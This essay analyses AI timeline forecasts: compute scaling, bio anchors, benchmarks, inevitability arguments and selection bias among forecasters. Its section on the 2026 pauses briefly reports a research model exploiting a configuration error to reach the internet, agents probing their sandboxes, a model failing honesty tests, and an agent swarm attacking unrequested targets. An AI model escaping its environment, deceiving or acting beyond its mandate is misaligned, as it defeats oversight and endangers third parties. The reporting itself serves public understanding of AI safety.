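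In a long draft report in 2020, Ajeya Cotra, then at Open Philanthropy, asked when a developer could afford to train a "transformative model", meaning one whose copies would change the world at least as much as the Industrial Revolution did. She concentrated on computing because many successful methods had existed for decades but worked well only once researchers could run them on a large scale. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks trends in AI, published a summary of the report.

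She also relied on scaling laws, regular relationships between the size of a training run and the performance of the resulting model. In *Scaling Laws for Neural Language Models* (2020), Kaplan, McCandlish and colleagues trained many language models and measured how badly each one predicted the next word. The error *L* fell with the amount of training computing *C* roughly as

*L* = *a* × *C*<sup>−*b*</sup>

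where *a* and *b* are constants and *b* was about 0.05. Ten times as much computing therefore cuts the error by about 11 per cent. The improvement is slow but very regular, so a developer can predict the error of a model much larger than any that exists.

Cotra used six comparisons with biology to estimate how much computing a transformative model would need. The table gives the median estimate for each comparison and the weight she assigned it. The last two columns apply the formula for *T*, starting from GPT-3 in 2020, to the growth in effective compute she expected (3.6-fold a year) and to the actual growth (about 10.7-fold).

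| What the training must match | Operations needed | Weight | Date at 3.6-fold growth | Date at 10.7-fold growth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A human brain's work from birth to age 32 | 10<sup>28</sup> | 5% | 2029 | 2025 |
| A brain-sized network, quick feedback | 10<sup>32</sup> | 15% | 2036 | 2029 |
| A network with as many parameters as the genome has bytes | 10<sup>33</sup> | 10% | 2038 | 2030 |
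| A brain-sized network, medium feedback | 3 × 10<sup>34</sup> | 30% | 2041 | 2031 |
| A brain-sized network, slow feedback | 10<sup>37</sup> | 20% | 2045 | 2034 |
| All nervous systems in the course of evolution | 10<sup>41</sup> | 10% | 2052 | 2037 |

"Feedback" here means how much experience the system needs before its trainers can tell whether a change has made it better or worse. Cotra considered values from one second to about thirty years, and called this the largest source of uncertainty in her report. She assigned the remaining 10 per cent to the possibility that all six estimates were too low.

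Her dates were later than those in the 3.6-fold column because she did not expect constant growth. She assumed that developers would never spend more than 1 per cent of the largest country's output on one training run, and that improvements in chips and algorithms would eventually level off. These assumptions gave an 8 per cent chance of transformative AI by 2030, 47 per cent by 2050 and 78 per cent by 2100. By 2022 she had moved her median from 2050 to 2040.

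In Astral Codex Ten's *What Happened With Bio Anchors?* (2026), Scott Alexander explains why Cotra's original date now looks too late. She was close on how much companies would spend and how fast chips would get cheaper, but she badly underestimated progress in algorithms. She expected them to become 1.3 times as efficient each year, and they became about three times as efficient. Her main source was a study of image recognition, in which the computing needed for a fixed result had halved every 16 months. She assumed a slower rate because she thought a transformative model would be harder to improve than a narrow benchmark. Later research found that progress was much faster on hard tasks than on easy ones like image recognition. When the analyst John Crox put measured growth rates into an updated version of her model, it gave a date of 2030.

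Alexander takes some comfort from how well the method works once one or two numbers are corrected. But he tests the corrected date of 2030 against what informed people currently expect, and many of them have seen the same growth rates, so agreement between the two doesn't show that either is right. The episode shows that a calculation can look confident even when one neglected number determines the answer. Cotra had said openly that she spent the least time on algorithms, yet her model gave less than a 10 per cent chance to dates as early as today's typical forecast. Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research, an AI safety organisation, had warned that the model was overconfident because it treated important growth rates as fixed and known.

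### Why fast growth brings dates together

Suppose two forecasters disagree by a factor of 1,000 about how much more computing human-level AI needs. If computing doubles every two years, or grows 1.41-fold a year, their dates are about 20 years apart (ln 1,000 / ln 1.41). If it grows fivefold a year, their dates are only 4.3 years apart. Fivefold is a reasonable round number for the present because it lies between two recent growth rates: the computing used for the largest training runs has grown about 3.6-fold a year, and effective compute about 10.7-fold.

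Cotra's six estimates span thirteen orders of magnitude, but at 10.7-fold annual growth in computing they produce dates within about twelve years of one another. Kurzweil similarly wrote in 2001 that errors of several orders of magnitude in his figure for the brain would move his dates by relatively few years.

Fast growth in computing can produce a cluster of near dates without any hype, because people who disagree about almost everything except the growth rate would give dates just as close together. So if company heads all say 2027 to 2029, it isn't necessarily because they are copying one another or need the same investors. This doesn't rule hype out, since forecasters who copied each other would produce the same cluster. The calculation also assumes that each forecaster thinks only more computing is needed, because someone who thinks an idea is missing has no *F* to put into the formula.

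The growth of computing explains the published researchers' change of mind less well. Between 2022 and 2023, their date for high-level machine intelligence (HLMI) moved thirteen years earlier. A researcher who expected fivefold growth a year and changed only the estimate of *F* would have had to lower it by a factor of 5<sup>13</sup>, or more than a billion, to move that far. Probably few respondents did so. They more likely changed their minds because ChatGPT impressed them, which isn't an extrapolation from the growth of computing.

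### When growth slows

Growth this fast can't continue for long, because most of it comes from spending. According to Epoch AI, the computing used in AI training grew about ten-billion-fold between 2010 and 2022, or nearly sevenfold a year. If chip prices halved every two and a half years, the rate Cotra used, cheaper chips would have contributed a factor of only about 28 over those twelve years. Most of the rest must have come from developers using more chips for longer. To maintain the pace, companies have to keep raising more money, and confident forecasts help them do so. The growth of computing and commercial hype are therefore not entirely separate explanations.

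Suppose computing keeps growing fivefold a year for four years, then slows to 1.41-fold a year, the old pace of doubling every two years. Computing would grow 625-fold in the first four years. A target that requires 100,000 times the initial amount would then still need a further 160-fold increase, which would take another 14.6 years at the slower rate.

| Extra computing needed | Wait if growth stays fivefold | Wait if growth slows after four years |
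|---|---|---|
| 100 times | 2.9 years | 2.9 years |
| 1,000 times | 4.3 years | 5.4 years |
| 10,000 times | 5.7 years | 12.0 years |
| 100,000 times | 7.2 years | 18.6 years |
| 1,000,000 times | 8.6 years | 25.3 years |

Forecasters who expect a slowdown will therefore tend to say either "soon" or "much later". Suppose someone has no idea how much computing is needed and considers every order of magnitude up to a million equally likely. This person should give human-level AI a chance of about 12 per cent in each of the next four years, or 47 per cent in total. After that the chance drops to 2.5 per cent a year, and the remaining probability is spread over two decades. Two people with slightly different guesses about *F* can therefore have medians many years apart, even if they agree about the technology and have read the same evidence.

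In her 2022 *Two year update on my personal AI timelines*, Cotra put the chance of transformative AI at 35 per cent by 2036, 50 per cent by 2040 and 60 per cent by 2050. The chance rises by nearly 4 percentage points a year between 2036 and 2040, but by only 1 point a year in the following decade. One reader thought this slowdown was too sharp because nobody can be very sure when growth in computing will slow. Another reader asked the AI Futures Project how its uncertainty would change as new data came in. The group replied that later dates spread out over more years, partly because it expects growth in computing and in the number of researchers to slow.

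Redwood Research's *My AGI timeline updates from GPT-5 (and 2025 so far)* (2025) estimated that if the length of task AI can complete kept doubling every 170 days, AI would reliably do month-long tasks in about four years and might then start to speed up AI research substantially. Growth in computing would probably begin to slow at around the same time, so a small delay could become a long one if the fast growth ended just before AI reached that point. Reaching it early would have the opposite effect if AI systems then took over much of the research.

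### What the trends show now

The computing used to train new models has already stopped growing smoothly. In *Why GPT-5 used less training compute than GPT-4.5 (but GPT-6 probably won't)* (2025), Epoch AI concluded that OpenAI had trained its new flagship, GPT-5, with less computing than GPT-4.5, and expected GPT-6 to use more again. Redwood Research took GPT-5 as some evidence that OpenAI saw weaker returns from making the basic model larger than from reinforcement learning, a later stage of training in which the model practises tasks and is rewarded for success.

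AI capability kept rising, at least by the best-known measure. METR times skilled people on software tasks, runs AI systems on the same tasks, and estimates each system's time horizon, the length of task at which it succeeds half the time. In METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), the time horizon was 60 minutes for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in early 2025, and 214 minutes for GPT-5, released that August. Time horizons had doubled about every 196 days since 2019, but about every 89 days since 2024.

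Forecasters can still say that capability follows *effective* compute, since better algorithms made up for the missing chips. But researchers measure progress in algorithms by how much less computing a system needs to reach a given level of performance, so if performance rises and computing doesn't, they attribute the difference to better algorithms. This makes the claim close to true by definition, and we can't use it to predict how fast the algorithms will improve next year.

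Extrapolating the time horizon directly avoids this problem. In METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* (2026), an early version of Claude Mythos Preview had a horizon of at least 16 hours. A working year is about 2,000 hours, or 125 times as long, which is just under seven doublings. Starting from spring 2026, AI would reach a one-year horizon around the end of 2027 at the faster rate and around the end of 2029 at the slower one. Requiring ten working years before calling a system human-level would add less than a year to the earlier date and just under two years to the later one.

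METR has warned against putting so much weight on its numbers. In *Impact of modelling assumptions on time horizon results* (2026), it corrected its method and lowered the values for recent models by up to 20 per cent. This correction makes little difference to the trend, because horizons that double every 89 days make up a 20 per cent reduction in a month. A bigger problem is that METR says its present tasks cannot reliably measure horizons above 16 hours, so the trend is hardest to read at the long horizons where it would be most informative. This also affects other forecasts that rely on METR's measurements, such as the first version of the AI Futures Project's model, which used them to set the amount of effective compute needed to fully automate coding.

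People who follow the trends closely have recently been too cautious. Cotra, who now works at METR, published forecasts for 2026 in January, and by March she thought her predictions about software engineering were much too conservative (*I underestimated AI capabilities again*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). She also revisited her prediction that AI would not get a paper into a top mathematics journal. She had decided it was wrong, but on a closer look found the case ambiguous (*Hurtling through 2026*, Planned Obsolescence, 2026). Her errors count against the idea that people who extrapolate from trends always predict too much, though they come from a single year.

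### From a trend to human level

The weakest step in the argument is the inference from a measured trend to human-level AI. A scaling law predicts how well a model will guess the next word, and a time horizon measures performance on software tasks that a computer can usually score. Neither specifies which value would count as human level, so the forecaster has to choose one, usually with no way to check the choice in advance.

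Gary Marcus, a cognitive scientist and persistent critic of current AI, made this objection in *Deep Learning Is Hitting a Wall* (2022). He argued that the quantities that improve with scale do not measure real comprehension, and that scaling laws are observations that may stop holding, as Moore's law may. Yann LeCun, who did some of the early work on neural networks, objects to the kind of system being scaled. He thinks a machine needs a model of the physical world that lets it predict the results of its actions, and that learning to predict text does not provide one. In Alliancy's *For Yann Le Cun, LLMs will not lead to human intelligence* (2026), he calls large language models "not a viable path" to human-level intelligence.

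If Marcus is right that scale does not bring comprehension, AI systems should keep failing at problems unlike those in their training. Results from 2026 make his view harder to maintain. ARC-AGI-3, a set of interactive puzzles from the ARC Prize Foundation, tests whether a system can work out unfamiliar rules, and people can solve all of its environments. When the foundation released it in March, the best AI system scored 0.5 per cent. In *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the foundation reported in September that the model scored 62.7 per cent under standard conditions, and 99.9 per cent with software that helped it to manage its memory. QbitAI's *The last high wall of AI mathematics has fallen!* (2026) reports that the best score on the hardest level of FrontierMath, a collection of research-level mathematics problems, rose from about 5 per cent in July 2025 to 97.6 per cent in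 September 2026. However, Epoch AI corrected and shortened the problem set between those dates.

These results are strong evidence that language models can solve new kinds of problem, but much weaker evidence that human-level AI is close. Expansión's *AGI has arrived* (2026) reports that the ARC Prize Foundation said it was not claiming that GPT-6 Astra is AGI, and that Marcus disputes that it is. Developers can optimize for a benchmark once it exists, and people choose benchmark puzzles that are short enough to run thousands of times and clear enough to mark. A rise from almost zero to almost full marks in six months may therefore reflect the narrowness of the test more than progress in AI.

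Benchmarks can also be faulty. In February 2026 OpenAI examined 138 problems that models often failed in SWE-bench Verified, a popular coding benchmark. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI wants to retire the AI coding benchmark that everyone has been competing on*, at least 59.4 per cent of those problems had tests that reject correct solutions, and leading models had seen some of the benchmark's problems in training. The first fault makes AI look worse than it is and the second makes it look better, so no simple adjustment would correct the scores.

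AI has seemed less capable at ordinary work than on benchmarks. *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2025?* (2026), from the careers-advice organisation 80,000 Hours, recalls that the first models trained to reason became much better at mathematics and code, but could not carry this over to booking a flight or organising an event. A senior employee of an AI company told 80,000 Hours that this had lengthened his timeline, because he had hoped that skill in easily checked subjects would spread to the rest. By early 2026 many people thought newer systems were overcoming the problem. Yet the organisation's later review, *What the hell happened with AGI timelines in 2026?*, has a chapter headed "AI still struggles to run a business".

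Part of a trend may also come from a step that developers can't repeat. 80,000 Hours' *What the hell happened with AGI timelines* attributes more than two thirds of the reasoning models' improvement to giving them more time to think, which takes more chips each time. The 2026 review includes in its evidence that this effect "wasn't as big as believed". Analysts had already used the first estimate to forecast later dates for human-level AI, so even a well-measured trend can mislead people who are wrong about its cause.

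The benchmark results weaken LeCun's objection less than Marcus's, because a system could solve every written puzzle and still lack a good model of the physical world. But LeCun's objection is to language models, and would delay human-level AI only until somebody found another approach. Eliezer Yudkowsky, an early writer on the dangers of AI, argued similarly against Cotra's late date that if existing methods would take until the 2050s, researchers would probably discover better ones before then. Alexander notes that no such discovery has yet been necessary. Kurzweil would call it the next S-curve, but nobody can predict its date by extrapolation.

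People can accept every measured trend in computing and still disagree by decades about when human-level AI will arrive, because we can't learn from measurements of computing how much difficult work will remain once AI is good at programming.

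## Whether progress to human-level AI is inevitable

Some forecasters not only give a date for advanced AI but also call it inevitable. In January 2026 Dario Amodei wrote that humanity was entering "a rite of passage, both turbulent and inevitable", according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). Sam Altman had used the word "unstoppable" in a 2021 essay, *Moore's Law for Everything*, as Fisher and Severini report. If human-level AI is inevitable, we hardly need hype or selection to explain confident forecasts, because the forecasters are describing what will happen. But people who call it inevitable can mean very different things.

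### Possible, likely and unavoidable

It helps to separate three claims:

1. Human-level AI is possible, because nothing in nature rules it out.
2. Human-level AI is likely if people keep investing in it.
3. Human-level AI will come whatever people choose.

The Channel Tunnel illustrates the difference between the last two. Engineers began digging under the sea in the early 1880s and were making good progress, but the British government stopped them in 1882 because it feared an invasion. The tunnel opened in 1994. A forecaster in 1881 who extrapolated the rate of digging would have predicted the opening about a century too early.

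Trends in computing support the second claim at most. The computing used to train AI has grown so fast mostly because developers have spent more. The trend reflects their decisions to buy chips, so we can't use it to learn what would happen if they bought fewer. Even the second claim needs a further assumption about how much computing is enough for human-level AI.

If *c* is the chance that investment continues, the overall chance of human-level AI by year *t* is

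*P*(AI by *t*) = *c* × *P*(AI by *t*, if investment continues) + (1 − *c*) × *P*(AI by *t*, if it stops)

Suppose someone thinks there is an 80 per cent chance that investment will continue, and that human-level AI by 2040 is 60 per cent likely if it does and 10 per cent likely if it doesn't. Their overall estimate for human-level AI by 2040 is then 50 per cent. Someone who accepts the third claim thinks that, given enough time, human-level AI is almost certain whether or not investment continues.

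Some of the best-known forecasts apply only if work on AI continues. AI Impacts told researchers to assume that science would continue without major disruption when estimating the arrival of high-level machine intelligence (HLMI). The AI Futures Project expected a superhuman AI researcher in 2027 if nobody deliberately slowed progress. A headline that omits these conditions makes the forecasters seem to think nobody can stop AI.

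### Believers and sceptics

Fisher and Severini call people who expect AI to transform society "transformationalists". Strong transformationalists, such as Vinge and Kurzweil, are certain that it will, while weak ones, such as Nick Bostrom, only think it likely. Bostrom wrote in 2009 that a "posthuman" future depended on present trends in technology continuing and on superintelligence being feasible. He thought both conditions would probably hold but could not guarantee either.

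The sceptics also differ in how much they claim to know. Weak sceptics make long-range forecasts but expect growth to slow. Theodore Modis, whose data Kurzweil used, argues that anything subject to competition eventually levels off in an S-curve. Kurzweil replies that they disagree only about when this will happen. The timing is hard to predict. In 2005 Modis fitted an S-curve to internet adoption and expected it to level off at around 72 per cent of people, but adoption in the United States is now about 92 per cent. Strong sceptics doubt that anybody can usefully forecast so far ahead. The economist Daron Acemoglu, for example, limited his analysis of AI's effects to ten years.

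Fisher and Severini trace these disagreements to three non-technical questions. The first is whether anything non-biological can be intelligent, and whether we could recognise it if it were. The philosophers John Searle and Colin McGinn have argued that we understand the mind too poorly to try to build one. The second is how much history a forecaster should use. Kurzweil begins his curve just after the Big Bang, while most economists would not trust a trend that old. The third is whether new ideas will keep overcoming obstacles faster than new obstacles appear. Growth accelerates if they do, continues at a steady rate if the two stay in balance, and stagnates if obstacles appear faster.

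Fisher and Severini say that none of these questions is open to scientific proof. That is too pessimistic about the last one, because economists can measure how much research it takes to produce a given improvement. *Are Ideas Getting Harder to Find?* (Bloom, Jones and colleagues, 2020), which Fisher and Severini cite, estimated that the output of a given amount of research halves about every 13 years. The AI Futures Project calculated in November 2026 that AI alone had made progress at Anthropic 1.7 times as fast. That speed-up would offset about ten years of the decline (13 × ln 1.7 / ln 2). One company's experience can't settle what will happen to the whole economy, and ideas may be getting harder to find more quickly in AI than elsewhere, but better measurements could change a reasonable person's mind.

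### Vinge's argument from competition

The best-known argument that nobody can prevent advanced AI comes from Vinge's *The Coming Technological Singularity* (1993). Largely because of the trend in computer hardware, Vinge said he would be surprised if superhuman intelligence arrived before 2005 or after 2030. The number of possible routes also gave him confidence: intelligent computers, large networks, closer links between people and machines, or biological improvements to the brain. If four independent routes each had an even chance of success, there would be a 94 per cent chance that at least one would succeed (1 − 0.5<sup>4</sup>). But he acknowledged that the first three depended heavily on better hardware, so a single obstacle could block all three.

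He also accepted that superhuman intelligence might be impossible. If single neurons did far more computing than most people believed, the computers of 1992 might fall short of the brain by a factor of ten billion. In that case, he expected hardware to stop improving in the early 2000s because engineers would be unable to automate its increasingly complex design. But he wrote that "if the technological Singularity can happen, it will". Even governments in "deadly fear" of it would carry on, because forbidding advances in automation "merely assures that someone else will get them first".

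His argument has four premises:

1. Each advance in automation gives its owner a large economic or military advantage.
2. People will pursue that advantage even if they fear where it leads.
3. If some of them stop, others are able to continue.
4. No law or agreement can restrain everyone.

Advancing AI does give companies a competitive advantage at present. 80,000 Hours' *Why Silicon Valley can't slow down AI on its own* (2026) points out that a company that holds back for a week gives its rivals a chance to win its customers, investors and best researchers. But Vinge also argued that nobody could keep a superhuman machine confined, and that human extinction was a possible result. A builder gains no advantage from a machine it can't control. Competition therefore explains why people would take every step towards such a machine except the last, unless they doubt the danger or can't tell which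 step is the last.

Whether fear can outweigh the advantage depends on what everyone else is doing. Let *G* be what a company gains by continuing, *L* what it loses in a catastrophe, and *q* how much its own decision to continue adds to the chance of one. It has reason to continue if

*G* > *q* × *L*

Suppose an AI company would lose twenty times as much in a catastrophe as it stands to gain from its work. If its rivals are racing ahead anyway, its own work might add only 1 percentage point to the risk. Its expected loss is then 0.01 × 20 = 0.2 times the potential gain, so it continues. If everyone else has stopped, its work might add 10 points, which makes the expected loss 0.1 × 20 = 2 times the gain, so it stops too. Its decision depends on what its rivals do, even if its fears stay the same. OpenAI's rules fit this pattern. According to 80,000 Hours, OpenAI said in 2025 that it might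 relax its safety requirements if a competitor released a high-risk system without them.

Vinge's "someone else" also needs the means to carry on. In an interview with ChinaTalk, Amodei said that three to five companies in the United States could make models at or near the frontier, and that DeepSeek had added one in China. He said DeepSeek's ability to stay near the frontier depended on getting chips on a much larger scale than it had so far. Anthropic calls computing power the most important ingredient of frontier AI, and says governments can protect or squander the American lead in it. Governments that can limit the supply of chips can therefore reduce the number of competitors.

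Restricting chips would become less effective over time. If algorithms become three times as efficient each year and chip prices halve every two and a half years, the cost of training a given model falls about fourfold a year. A training run that costs $1 billion now would cost about $4 million in four years, which thousands of organisations could afford. Costs would probably fall more slowly if the leading companies stopped, since much of the progress in algorithms comes from their experiments. Even so, restricting chips seems more likely to delay human-level AI than to prevent it permanently.

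Agreements between governments have a mixed record. Most countries joined the 1972 convention against biological weapons and kept to it, but the Soviet Union secretly built such weapons for years afterwards. Training a frontier model takes huge data centres, which may be easier to find than a biological laboratory. Suspicion could still make an agreement impossible, because governments that assume their rivals will never agree have little reason to negotiate. *AI and nationalism are a deadly combination* criticises Amodei for ignoring the "security dilemma", in which each country mistakes the other's defensive steps for aggression, leading to an arms race that neither wanted.

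Vinge therefore gives good reasons to think that one company or country would find it hard to stop alone, but he doesn't show that companies and countries couldn't stop together. Near the end of his argument, he concedes that people are "the initiators" and that even the largest avalanche starts with something small. He thought people could influence how the singularity would happen, but not whether it would.

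### Momentum and self-fulfilling predictions

Vinge comes close to technological determinism, the view that technology develops along a path that human choices cannot much alter. The historian Thomas Hughes, who studied electricity networks and other large systems, proposed "technological momentum" as an alternative. He argued that people can shape a system fairly easily while it is young, but that changing its direction becomes much harder as it gains expensive equipment, trained staff and companies that depend on it. One of his examples was the German chemical industry, which learned to make ammonia under high pressure before the First World War. Afterwards its engineers looked for other uses for their skills and equipment, and made methanol and then petrol from coal.

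A determinist expects much the same result whoever provides the money. Hughes thought that a system's momentum came from earlier choices and that it could be lost if enough money and people left. His account fits AI better. When Shane Legg and his colleagues founded DeepMind in 2010, a few sceptical investors could have ended the project with almost no effect on anyone else. Today a similar decision would affect data centres, thousands of employees and shareholders in some of the world's largest companies. AI has become much harder to stop, but only because people chose to invest so much in it.

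A prediction can help create momentum, as Moore's law illustrates. In 1965 Gordon Moore, who later co-founded Intel, noticed that the number of components on a chip was doubling every year and predicted that this would continue for a decade. In 1975 he changed the interval to two years. Chipmakers came to use his prediction as a timetable. Moore later called it more or less a self-fulfilling prophecy, because the industry drew up joint plans to stay on the curve and each company knew it would lose to its rivals if it fell behind.

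Bloom and colleagues found that doubling the density of chips took over 18 times as many researchers as it had in the early 1970s. Density therefore kept doubling on schedule because research effort rose steeply, though anyone who looked only at the trend might have thought that chips improved by themselves.

Something similar can happen in AI. The head of a company forecasts human-level AI within a few years, and investors who find this credible provide money, as OpenAI's investors did in 2025. The company uses it to buy computing power and train a larger model, which performs better than the last one, as scaling laws predict. The forecaster then cites the improvement as evidence for the forecast, and more people invest.

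Hype and the growth of computing can be parts of one process. A bold promise can attract a company's first investors before it has much to show them. Once the company has customers, staff and long-term electricity contracts, it would keep growing for some time even if people lost interest in the promise. Fisher and Severini conclude that if AGI becomes inevitable, it will be largely because enough powerful competitors believed it was.

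Investors can pay for a larger AI model, but their confidence cannot make it work better. In the 1960s governments and aircraft makers spent heavily on supersonic airliners, convinced that they were the future, yet passengers still fly slower than sound. Machine translation lost its American funding in 1966 because the results had not matched the promises. Progress in AI since 2020 is therefore evidence about the technology, even though hype helped attract the funding.

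Each improvement also costs more than the last. Under the scaling laws, each further cut of about 11 per cent in a model's error takes ten times as much computing. If nothing else improved, a developer who had paid $100 million for one such cut would pay $1 billion for the next and $10 billion for the one after that. Better algorithms and cheaper chips lower these sums, but at some point investors will expect results as well as forecasts.

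### Whether the spending is evidence

People often cite spending by large technology companies as a sign that human-level AI must be near, arguing that such companies would not risk so much money on a fantasy. Tom's Hardware (2026) reported in *Google, Microsoft, Meta, and Amazon capex spending to hit $725 billion in 2026* that these four companies planned to invest 77 per cent more than the year before. Much of this money is for data centres and their chips.

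The companies investing in AI often make the forecasts themselves or have close ties to those who do. Google owns DeepMind, whose co-founders expect AGI around 2028. Microsoft is a long-standing partner of OpenAI, and Amazon sells access to OpenAI's models. Microsoft and Google's parent company, Alphabet, both bought shares in Anthropic in November. If Demis Hassabis says that AGI is two or three years away and Google then builds data centres on his advice, treating the forecast and the data centres as separate evidence counts his opinion twice.

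The spending suggests that the companies are sincere, because it would be a very expensive way to support a claim they thought was false. But they don't have to be confident that they will succeed. If AGI would bring a company twenty times what it invests, even a 10 per cent chance of success makes the investment worth twice its cost on average. The companies could also be spending to meet ordinary demand. Anthropic's sales, for example, have grown very fast. Meta is one of the four big spenders despite Mark Zuckerberg's disappointment with the progress of AI agents.

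The $725 billion in spending matters more as a cause of progress than as evidence of when human-level AI will arrive. It will buy a great deal of computing, which should bring human-level AI closer if more computing is what it needs. But a forecaster who has extrapolated the growth of computing has already counted this effect, because spending like this sustains that growth.

The spending also cannot keep growing at 77 per cent a year for long. At that rate, the four companies would invest about $4 trillion in 2029 and $22 trillion in 2032, the latter nearly a fifth of last year's world output. They would have to slow down or earn enormous sums from AI long before then.

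### The pauses of 2026

In the second half of 2026, two leading developers stopped voluntarily, although only briefly. We would not expect this if every leading developer had too much to lose by stopping.

| When | What the company did | What followed |
|---|---|---|
| August | OpenAI paused training of its most advanced models for two weeks | It released GPT-6 Astra in September |
| September | OpenAI paused training of its most capable models again | It resumed on 1 October |
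| September | OpenAI cancelled the October release of GPT-6.1 Astra | It released GPT-6.2 Astra in November |
| November | Anthropic postponed training its next model by at least six weeks | It plans to start in January, or later if it is not satisfied with its safety work |

OpenAI paused training in August because it had found security risks in Astra (Miranda, *OpenAI detiene el entrenamiento de sus modelos de IA más avanzados*, 2026). It paused again after a research model used a configuration error to gain limited access to the internet (The Straits Times, *OpenAI resumes frontier AI training after security overhaul*, 2026). Before resuming, OpenAI cut off internet access, had teams of AI agents try to break out of their restricted environments, and fixed the flaws they found. GPT-6.1 Astra had failed safety and alignment tests, including tests of honesty (Stanciuc, *OpenAI cancels October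 launch of GPT-6.1 Astra after failed safety tests*, 2026).

OpenAI doesn't seem to have lost its position because of the delays. Bloomberg's *OpenAI Unveils New Astra AI Model After Scrapping Prior Release* (2026) reports OpenAI's claim that GPT-6.2 Astra did better than Anthropic's most powerful Fable model on a test of multistep professional work, at a fraction of the cost. OpenAI was also raising money at a valuation of $1.25 trillion, up from $852 billion in June. This is evidence that a short pause need not be ruinous. But competition may have limited how long OpenAI was willing to wait. 80,000 Hours reports that outside testers told OpenAI they couldn't tell whether the original Astra was safe, and that the company released it anyway.

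Amodei had meanwhile called for the whole industry to slow down, though he said this did not mean halting. In *We Must Pace the Frontier* (2026), published in September, he gave two reasons: AI had begun to speed up its own development, and a swarm of OpenAI's agents had attacked targets nobody had asked them to. He wanted companies to admit outside evaluators, and democratic countries to coordinate limits on the rate of progress and seek an understanding with authoritarian governments. He thought even an extra year or two could greatly reduce the risk.

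On 30 November, Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, announced that the company would postpone its next model and wait 14 days before using any new frontier model to improve later ones, according to The Straits Times' *Anthropic CEO Amodei outlines plan to put ‘speed limit’ on AI*. He recommended that the law require a wait of 60 to 90 days. Diario TI's *Amodei pide leyes para frenar la IA de frontera* adds that he described Anthropic's measures as experiments, not permanent commitments, and wants regulators to be able to block the training of models whose abilities advance faster than their safety.

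Critics doubt that this matters much. techtrenches.dev's *Same Song, New Ticker* points out that nobody outside Anthropic can check when training would have begun, and that the company kept releasing products, including new versions of Fable and Mythos ten days before its shares began trading. It accepts that Anthropic probably did postpone something, because the company had already told investors so in its prospectus. Anthropic's shares rose by about 7 per cent on the morning of the announcement, though index funds also had to buy the stock that day.

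The mathematician Olle Häggström objects to the length of the delay. In *Dario Amodei quantifies how much Anthropic is willing to pace the frontier* (2026), he supposes that six more generations of Claude will follow once AI starts to improve itself. Six waits of 14 days total 84 days, while six waits of 60 to 90 days would total 12 to 18 months, roughly the time Amodei said in September could make a real difference. Both totals are upper limits, because researchers could keep working with the previous model during each wait.

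The pauses so far would hardly change anyone's forecast, and they are compatible with the belief that AI is inevitable. If time horizons keep doubling every 89 days, a six-week pause sets a company back by less than half a doubling. The reasons for the pauses matter more, because they show that a forecast of dangerous AI can delay what it predicts. Amodei warned in September that AI agents might soon take over the internet, and then slowed his own company's work. Optimistic forecasts can also speed up AI development by attracting money.

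In *We Must Pace the Frontier, Part 2* (2026), Amodei still calls stopping or pausing AI development "both infeasible and undesirable", partly because he thinks authoritarian states must not build it first. Zvi Mowshowitz replies in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay* that this is an objection to pausing while China continues. He wants Amodei to say whether he would favour an indefinite pause that included everyone. No group of leading companies or countries has tried a joint pause of even a few months, so nobody yet knows whether one would hold.

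## Selection of who forecasts and who is heard

The forecasts that reach the public could be decades too early even if nobody exaggerates and everybody reads the trends in computing sensibly. This would happen if people who expect human-level AI soon were more likely to be heard than people who don't. Such selection could occur at four points. People choose whether to enter the field, and then whether to volunteer a forecast. Editors and researchers choose which forecasts to publish and keep, and each community chooses whom to listen to.

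### Who enters the field

A student who expects human-level AI within her career has a better reason to study it than one who expects it in 2150. AI Impacts' *Selection bias from optimistic experts* argues that people who start out optimistic about AI are more likely to become AI researchers, and that the researchers most optimistic about human-level AI are more likely to move into work on AGI. Their optimism may come from temperament or from how they interpret the history of technology, rather than from anything they learned in the field.

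This filter can have a large effect. Suppose 100 people know equally much about AI, and their estimates of the time until human-level AI run from 5 to 104 years, with one person at each year. The median estimate is about 54 years. If 40 per cent of the 36 people who expect it within 40 years enter the field, and 10 per cent of the other 64 do, the field has on average 14.4 members from the first group and 6.4 from the second, or 20.8 in total. The 26 people with estimates of 30 years or less supply 10.4 of these members, which is half, so the median estimate in the field is about 30 years.

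The median has fallen by 24 years, although nobody in the example is biased, knows more than the others, or has changed their mind. A poll answered by every member of the field would still give a median of 30 years.

AI Impacts looked for this pattern in its cleaned version of the collection that MIRI's contractors assembled. The table shows the medians from its *Group Differences in AI Predictions* for predictions made since 2000.

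| Group | Forecasters | Median year |
|---|---|---|
| AGI researchers | 13 | 2033 |
| Other AI researchers | 16 | 2051 |
| Futurists | 6 | 2031 |
| Others | 6 | 2101 |
| All | 41 | 2042 |

The median forecasts of AGI researchers and other AI researchers are 18 years apart. Grace (2015) reports in *Why do AGI researchers expect AI so soon?* that 11 of the 13 AGI researchers were more optimistic than the median AI researcher. If the two groups held the same views, chance would produce such a lopsided result only about one time in twenty.

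The classification was rough, however. A colleague of Grace's sorted the forecasters quickly, using what he knew about them and some web searches. He didn't think he had looked at their predicted dates first, but he probably knew some of them. The predictions were also made over a period of at least twelve years, and AI Impacts did not check whether the AGI researchers had made theirs earlier. If they had, part of the gap would disappear if we compared how many years ahead each group predicted human-level AI instead of the calendar dates.

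Selection looks weaker among other groups. *When Will AI Exceed Human Performance?* (2017) compares machine-learning researchers with the roboticists and other AI experts in a separate survey, and the three groups' median dates for HLMI are within eight years of each other. AI Impacts also found little difference between computer scientists and other academics in a 2011 survey by Oxford's Future of Humanity Institute. Optimism about human-level AI seems to affect who works on AGI more than who becomes a computer scientist.

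That can still distort the overall picture, because AGI researchers supply far more than their share of forecasts. They made up 45 per cent of the AI researchers in the table, though AGI was then a small specialism. Of the surveys AI Impacts had recorded, 80 per cent targeted AI or AGI researchers, and about half of those targeted AGI researchers in particular.

### Expertise, the planning fallacy and wishful thinking

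AGI researchers might give earlier dates for other reasons. They may be close enough to the work to see that human-level AI is coming before others do. They may also be subject to the planning fallacy, the tendency to underestimate how long one's own project will take. Grace finds it hard to believe that selection contributes nothing to the gap, but she doesn't claim that it explains all of it. If their earlier dates reflect greater expertise, we should give AGI researchers' forecasts extra weight, whereas selection and the planning fallacy are reasons to discount them.

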